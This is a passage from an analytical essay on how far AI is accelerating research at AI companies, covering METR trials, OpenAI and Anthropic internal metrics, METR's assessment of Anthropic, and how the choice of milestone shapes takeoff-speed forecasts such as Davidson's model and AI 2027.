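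Lee also doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, or last long enough between repairs to be worth using. He adds that much of the knowledge in chip factories is not in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. She thinks poor control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their hardware does. Her reply is more convincing about knowledge than about repairs, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week needs a new motor however good its software is. More capable AI might design a better motor, but factories would still have to build it in large numbers.

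Cotra considers self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. They could track their disagreement before then by estimating how many people AI still needs, since that number can fall gradually from billions to zero. The number may become hard to estimate as it nears zero. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows which of those people AI could do without.

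## What has been measured inside AI companies

No AI company has published the results of working without its people or without its AI, so researchers have used other measures, such as how long programmers take with and without AI, how often AI agents finish a task, how much code a company writes and how fast its models' test scores rise. Test scores come closest to measuring AI progress, but AI's contribution to their rise is also the hardest to estimate.

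### Developers with and without AI

The cleanest measurement of labour comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* It followed 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each developer listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could use AI, most chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

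Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. That is a labour multiplier of 1/1.19, or about 0.84, so they got less done in the same time. The tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, so the result cannot be explained by developers tending to use AI on harder tasks.

The trial is weaker evidence about AI companies. It had only 16 participants, all working on code they knew very well, where a model probably helps least. The models it tested are also long out of date. Nate Rush, a METR researcher, told IBM that the trial measured only time, which is one aspect of productivity.

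METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer models that reached the opposite conclusion, that AI materially speeds developers up. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld some tasks. They expected AI to make the work much faster and did not want to risk doing it by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true speed-up is 10/7.5, or 1.33. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI would help with out of the trial, the remaining seven take six hours with AI, and the measured speed-up is 1.17. For this reason, METR thinks the real effect was probably larger than its data showed.

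Many developers also now run several agents at once. A developer who starts four tasks together and finishes them all two hours later has spent two hours on each by the clock, but an average of half an hour per task. A good trial also needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

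### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Much of the evidence from inside AI companies is employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and the 2025 trial is the best reason to distrust such estimates. The developers in the trial expected AI to make them 24% faster. It slowed them down, but afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If "20% faster" means taking 20% less time, they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

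Rush said the study could not explain the gap. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, suggested that people keep asking a model to solve the whole problem at once because this is more fun, even if it rarely works. Dividing newer estimates by 1.5 would not reliably correct them. That factor comes from a few open-source developers who used much weaker models, and the error may be larger or smaller when the real speed-up is large.

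Surveys at AI companies have further problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report. METR concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic had framed them poorly, and calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get at all. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

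The reported speed-up also depends on which average is used. Commenters in *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, discussed an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean of over 3. One commenter did not believe the figures and cited METR's trial. A mean this far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. For example, if nine people answer 2 and one answers 14, the median is 2 but the mean is 3.2.

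### Research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

Success rates at real tasks avoid some of these problems. OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. The first, released on 6 September 2026, mostly described activity. Its main figure, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), was that agents logged 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour by mid-August. In June, the agents were still working fewer hours than the people.

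An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, regardless of how much the agent achieves. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug that a person would find in twenty minutes still counts as a full workday. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so agents may not have caused the increase.

The September report also included success rates. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its charts. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40 and have unclear outcomes on 20, the chart shows a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The Rundown AI also points out that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

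The second report, from 18 November, concentrates on what agents complete by themselves. OpenAI estimates that, between March and October, their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, as the table shows. Three of the table's figures are from OpenAI's summary, and the other two are from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

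| Kind of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

By broader category, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. With capabilities this uneven, AI will meet a definition that covers every task only after it can already do many of them. OpenAI's agents would fail any definition that required them to write inference code as well as its engineers do, but they can already monitor most training runs.

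The 46% success rate covers tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and a researcher who does not know in advance which attempts will fail has to check them all. The rate therefore should not be used as the automated share in Amdahl's law. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts again from nothing if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes the person 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours on average, which saves about 11 minutes. At 46%, it takes 2.12 hours, which saves about 53 minutes but is a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Doubling the success rate saves more than four times as much of the researcher's time because checking takes the same time at either rate.

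OpenAI also warns that the rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. If the easier kind grows from 10% to 39% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 46% even though the agent has not improved. Changes in delegation could also lower the rate, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. Testing every new model on the same set of tasks would separate improvements in the agents from changes in delegation, at least until the tasks became too easy.

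### Ideas, spending and what researchers would give up

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) covers the parts of the November report about where ideas came from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another took credit for the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

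People may not judge fairly who had an idea, especially when the alternative is to credit a program. But these accounts fit the view that coming up with ideas will be one of the last tasks left to people, and they suggest that AI has started to do some of it. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking before anyone builds on it.

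OpenAI's usage figures suggest that its researchers value the agents despite this. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Researchers each ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. The researchers don't pay these prices, however, so the marginal agent may be of very little use.

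OpenAI also asked 28 researchers to choose between its latest internal model and the help of a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model. This small, hypothetical removal test suggests that they valued two years of AI improvement more than an extra colleague. It does not show how much more, and a researcher might prefer the model because it needs no managing.

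### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI leads, rather than how often AI succeeds. In September 2026, it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work.

The index is a closer measure of the automated share than OpenAI's success rates, because it covers the company's research as a whole. But it depends heavily on what counts as leading. If Claude was just short of leading on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over the threshold by August, and the index would have risen much faster than the amount of work AI saved. The index could also miss progress on tasks where Claude went from useless to helpful without taking the lead.

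Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If a model overrated its contribution by the same amount every month, that would distort the level more than the trend. The trend is also in doubt if the bias changed, for instance because a newer model took over and rated similar work higher. Anthropic could test for this by asking people to rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's rating.

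Even if the 26% index were perfectly accurate, it would not measure how much faster research went. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest unaided, the labour multiplier would be only 1.35. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the true multiplier at Anthropic could be much higher.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Code output is easier to measure than research output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because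 lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In METR's note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the real gain in research from producing more code. He divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding, that new code is as valuable as old code, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He also assumes that coding used to take half their time, which is roughly the median answer from people he asked. In the Cobb-Douglas case, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

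Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other work. Let *c* be the speed-up per hour of coding, *U* the resulting gain in research output per researcher, and σ the elasticity of substitution. In his model, the growth in code output is

*K* = *c*^σ × *U*^(1 − σ)

and *U* follows from *c* by the substitution formula given earlier, with an automated share of one half. Setting *K* to 8 and solving for different values of σ gives the table below.

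| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75 times | 5% | 2.6 times |
| 1/2 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster. They then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster, and they have a lot of time left for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so they need a much smaller speed-up to produce the same amount. The gain is between two and three times in both cases.

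The calculation also gives some evidence on σ. Without any substitution, a researcher could at most double both their research and the code that goes with it, so they could not produce eight times the code. Kwa considers a speed-up of more than 23 times implausible, which implies that σ is at least one half. If the extra code has some value, this is evidence against the strictest version of Amdahl's law for coding and other research tasks.

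That proviso is the weak point. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did tasks with and without AI, and they added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 reduces Kwa's estimate of the research gain from 2.8 to about 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for an elaborate chart of a minor result. Rush, who commented on a draft, thought the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times, which would make the research gain about 1.6.

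The assumption about time matters just as much. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, the gain in the Cobb-Douglas case is exactly 2, even if every new line of code is as good as an old one. But Kwa ignores any help that AI gives with reading, analysis or planning, which would raise the gain.

Kwa doubts that wordier AI code explains much of the later growth in output, because AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in that quarter, 5.8 times in the next and 8 times in the one after. His timing argument is a good one about wordiness, but it doesn't address marginal projects, which could well have multiplied as code became easier to produce.

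Kwa's central estimate is a labour multiplier of about 2.5, which he presents as his own opinion because others at METR disagree. He sees no conflict with Anthropic's judgment in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a labour multiplier of 2.8 makes research only 1.8 times as fast.

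### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of progress at an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

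METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate describes an observed acceleration and should not be read as a progress multiplier.

The public evidence for it rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines many benchmarks on one scale. In Epoch's method, each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score of the model on the benchmark is

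1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *k* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. It can then compare a weak old model with a strong new one even if no single test suits both, because other models have taken some of the same tests as each of them.

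METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison with the whole period from October 2023 to October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a short summary of the assessment, other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The index alone gives good reason to believe that progress had sped up, but little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4.

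The estimate changes when unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the estimate at about 1.7 before the latest internal results and 1.9 with them. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still see steady progress apart from a single jump at the model Mythos. The newer models make that interpretation harder to defend, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them independently.

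### Problems with the index

Growth on the index does not measure growth in usefulness, because the scale has no natural unit and the formula determines how far apart two models are. If a point near the top of the scale is worth less in practice than a point lower down, models gaining points twice as fast may be improving in practice at much less than twice the rate. METR also saw signs of the opposite, that the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

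When a model's score is close to perfect, a few faulty questions can greatly change its estimated capability. By the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark requires more than 17 times as large a rise in capability as going from 50% to 51%. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which means that the best models get nearly everything right. The estimates for the newest models depend on the benchmarks that are still hard for them.

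The benchmark tasks also have clear right answers. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on choosing a research direction, so progress on less well-defined work could be slower than the index suggests.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration at Anthropic is probably closer to 1.4, but under the second, the higher figure could be correct.

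OpenAI's numbers are a further reason for caution about extending the result to other companies. According to iXBT, OpenAI tracks its frontier models on an internal version of the same index and finds growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is less than 1.2 times Epoch's estimate for the frontier, which is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is not a proper estimate of OpenAI's acceleration, because the two periods overlap and the indexes differ, but it does not look like a doubling. OpenAI's researchers run thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, so heavy use of AI evidently does not guarantee that growth on the index will speed up as much as it did at Anthropic.

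### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic could have had more staff, more chips for experiments or better ideas, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9 increase, AI contributes 0.72. Without AI, the rate would then be 1.18, which gives an estimated progress multiplier of 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

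| Rate now without AI (old rate = 1) | Share of acceleration due to AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.18 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 122% | 2.4 |

The last row describes a company where progress would have slowed without AI because research is getting harder. The calculation assumes that AI didn't help during the earlier period. Researchers already used it in 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a somewhat higher multiplier.

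METR's other evidence on the cause comes mostly from interviews and surveys, which it found consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress but hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for the model Mythos 5.

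The usual problems with self-reports apply here. The heaviest users of the newest model are probably the people who benefit most from it, and a few very high answers could have raised the average. "Productive" may also mean different things to someone who writes evaluation software and someone who designs training methods. An employee who now does ten small projects they would otherwise have skipped could honestly answer 12, even if those projects are worth very little to the company.

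### Could 12 times the labour give 1.9 times the progress?

The staff estimate and the index may be consistent, because a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress when the number of chips is fixed. The following table illustrates this by treating the 12 as a labour multiplier and the 1.9 as a progress multiplier, though neither treatment is quite right.

| Exponent on labour, *a* | Progress if labour is 12 times | Labour needed for 1.9 times the progress |
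|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.3 times | 210 times |
| 0.25 | 1.9 times | 13 times |
| 0.35 | 2.4 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.55 | 3.9 times | 3.2 times |

With an exponent of 0.25, in the middle of Kwa's range, the two numbers agree almost exactly. This doesn't confirm either number, because nobody knows the exponent and some value will always make them fit. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a true 12-fold increase in labour would have made progress nearly four times as fast. The real labour multiplier would then be about 3, close to Kwa's estimate for earlier in the year, and the staff would have overestimated their gain by a factor of almost four.

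The two numbers also refer to different times. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, and the 12 describes work with a model that Anthropic finished near the end of that year. If AI's contribution grew during the year, as METR believes, the rate of progress in October 2026 was probably higher than the average. METR lists this among the reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration.

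If the low exponent is right, further gains in labour will speed up progress less than their size suggests. Doubling the labour multiplier from 6 to 12 would have sped up progress by only 19% with *a* = 0.25, compared with 46% with *a* = 0.55. A company whose staff's estimates of the multiplier doubled in a few months could therefore be close to much faster progress or hardly any closer than before.

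### Assistance rather than autonomy

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon would. OpenAI's interviews about where ideas come from also suggest that AI mainly assists people.

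This is strong evidence for the main complaint about all-tasks thresholds. Anthropic's AI cannot do the most important work of the company's researchers without them, so it is not human-level AI even if the list of tasks is restricted to AI research. Yet it has probably already made research considerably faster. A forecaster who waited for human-level AI would have missed this acceleration, unless it turns out to be small (closer to a factor of 1.1 than 1.9).

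METR had expected less. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, includes METR's explanation of why a marked acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a lot to compensate. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, training, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view. The weak-link argument may still be correct if the limit is at a higher speed than Anthropic has reached.

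### Redactions and replies

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full version is about 100 pages long. The redactions include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

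Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful to outsiders who doubt the benchmark index and want another way to check whether Anthropic's research sped up. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its team did not fully agree on the conclusions. Publishing that evidence might have increased disagreement about the acceleration, but other researchers could have joined the debate.

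METR was largely but not completely independent of Anthropic. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR mentions that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. These pressures would generally favour a result that Anthropic liked, but it is not obvious that Anthropic would like this one, since it is preparing to sell shares while its chief executive calls for a slowdown.

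In a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but disputes whether they were still below its early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could judge this only because it had also seen a private version.

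Some readers thought the result should not have surprised anyone. thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting similar results for months, and notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The companies' earlier claims were weaker evidence, though, because they had chosen which data to release. METR let outsiders examine a wider range of data, and they still reached a broadly similar conclusion.

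Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

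This is a reasonable argument for hiding how a training method works, but a less convincing one for hiding a single figure, such as the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Competitors would learn little from that figure about how to achieve the same growth. McCandlish promised that, in the following weeks, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. With figures for algorithmic efficiency before and after October 2025, outsiders could test the 1.9 against something other than benchmark scores.

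## What the choice of measure does to takeoff forecasts

If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, AI research has sped up while people still do the most important parts of it. A takeoff forecast that measures from the arrival of human-level AI leaves out this speedup, however large it becomes. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore disagree about how fast takeoff will be because they start measuring at different points.

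Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without AI would need 24 years to get from today's AI to HLMI and another ten to reach superintelligence. Suppose also that HLMI makes research ten times as fast. In one possible future, AI does not speed up research before HLMI. In another, the first four of the 24 years' worth of progress come at the pace without AI, the next eight at twice that pace, and the last twelve at four times that pace.

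| | No help before HLMI | Early help |
|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI | 24 | 11 |
| Years from HLMI to superintelligence | 1 | 1 |
| Years from the first doubling of the pace to superintelligence | 1 | 8 |
| Years until superintelligence | 25 | 12 |

Takeoff lasts one year in both futures if it is measured from HLMI, so that measure shows no difference between them. If it is measured from when AI first doubles the pace, takeoff lasts eight years with early help and one year without. By that measure, early help makes takeoff much slower, even though superintelligence arrives 13 years sooner. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AGI if the difficulty of building it is fixed, because the earlier systems do less to speed up the work.

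### Davidson's clock from 20% to 100%

Davidson starts measuring takeoff well before human-level AI. His main measure starts when AI could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily do every one. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. This includes a plumber's decisions about how to fix a leak but not the movements of the plumber's hands.

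Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if the necessary changes to the work would be profitable and organisations that prioritised them could finish within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who did the task. Davidson leaves cost out because he expects AI to be cheaper than people by the time it can do the work.

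Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's prediction that going from 20% to 100% automation will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The predicted takeoff therefore lasts about three years by Davidson's measure, but less than a year if it is measured from full automation to significantly superhuman AI. His framework extends Biological Anchors, an earlier forecast of when companies could afford the computing power for human-level AI, by adding the feedback from AI that helps with AI research.

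Davidson also considered measuring takeoff by its effect on the economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson reports a related measure, the time it takes for growth in world output to rise from 5% a year to 20%. But he relies mainly on capabilities, because economic effects may appear long after AI becomes dangerous. Physical constraints also limit these effects. In his model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same.

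The weighting by wages is the weak point of Davidson's measure for forecasting AI research. Few people work in AI research, so AI could take over the tasks specific to the field and barely change his percentage. In practice, an AI that writes good research code can also do a lot of other office work, so the percentage would rise somewhat. But research at a laboratory could still speed up a lot before AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy, in which case the takeoff period Davidson measures would also start late.

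Takeoff also ends late by this measure, because it lasts until AI can do all tasks. Davidson softens this threshold by defining AGI as AI that can do *virtually* all cognitive tasks. Suppose AI went from doing 20% of tasks to 98% in two years, then took ten more to learn the last 2%. If the threshold is read strictly, takeoff would last twelve years, most of them after the big changes.

### How AI 2027 gets a takeoff of one year

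Kokotajlo and Lifland start at the superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research but need not choose the experiments. In their scenario it arrives in March 2027. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, followed by the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is about twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The last is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead over people at every cognitive task.

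For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long people would take to cross it without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then divide this time by the progress multiplier, which rises on the way from one milestone to the next. Their simulation handles this with many random draws, but a formula gives the idea. If people alone would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂ by the same percentage for each unit of progress, the gap takes

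*H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to their medians.

| Gap | People alone | Progress multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

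By the formula, 118 years of human research take less than a year in total. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation puts superintelligence in April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The simulation's figure is probably longer because their ranges include some very slow cases. Their 80% interval for how long people working alone would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their 80% interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

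The four-year estimate for the first gap, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, is an average over several possibilities for what the coder might lack. The forecast gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or very close to one, because nobody can predict well which skills will prove hard. It gives a 25% chance that new training exercises could close the gap in about two years, and a 30% chance that those exercises would need much more computing power and take people about five years. The remaining 30% is for a missing scientific idea, which would also take about five years. These are guesses about how long the last few skills will take, which also determines when AI meets an all-tasks threshold.

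The one-year takeoff forecast starts when AI already makes progress five times as fast, so it leaves out the speed-up from one to five. The same simulation gives nine months if takeoff starts at the superhuman researcher instead. Davidson's three-year forecast covers a different period, from when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. It therefore makes little sense to treat the one-year forecast as three times as bold as the three-year one.

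The length of this takeoff also depends little on how much the coder helps. If the first multiplier were 2 instead of 5, the first gap would take about nine months instead of five, and the later gaps would not change. But if all the multipliers were five times too high, the formula would give a takeoff of more than four years. Partial automation has a much larger effect on when the coder arrives, which the takeoff forecast takes as given.

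### The AI Futures Model and its changing dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the AI Futures Model to replace this method. It forecasts an "automated coder" instead of the superhuman coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This removal test corresponds to Cotra's "parity" within a single kind of work.

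The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in about 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The group's views changed less because of new evidence about AI than because of these changes to the modelling. A forecaster's opinion about partial automation can move the forecast date of full automation by years, even with no change in the AI.

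The model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete, to estimate when AI will reach a length guessed to amount to an automated coder. It then moves that date earlier to account for AI's help with research. After the automated coder, progress depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of capabilities takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips. The model gave a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

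During 2026, the forecasts moved back towards their original dates. In the first quarter, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly, though the group had improved its modelling and felt somewhat more confident. The large change came three months later, in response to METR's work at Anthropic.

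### Automation that never reaches 100%

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model is an even better test of what an all-tasks threshold can miss, because in it AI never automates all of AI research. According to METR's note, Kwa wanted a simpler and less fragile model than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters while his has eight. Changing just one of those 33, which governs whether longer coding tasks get progressively easier for AI, could move the forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

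Kwa assumes that the automated share follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly in the middle and flattens out as it approaches 100%. Let *E* be effective compute and *E*₅₀ the amount at which AI can do half of the research. Then

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₅₀)^*v*

The left side of the equation is the ratio of the work AI can do to the work it cannot. It is 1 when the automated share is 50% and 99 when the share is 99%. The number *v* determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves, and Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/*v* is 3, raising the automated share from 50% to 99% requires multiplying effective compute by 99³, or about 970,000.

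In Kwa's starting assumptions, algorithms become five times as efficient and computing power grows 2.6-fold each year, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate, a 970,000-fold rise takes ln(970,000)/ln(13), or about 5.4 years. This calculation doesn't include any acceleration from the extra automation.

| Automated share | Rise in effective compute since 50% | Years since 50% | Labour multiplier |
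|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 20 times | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 729 times | 2.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 970,000 times | 5.4 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 billion times | 8.1 | 1,000 |
| 100% | No amount is enough | Never | No limit |

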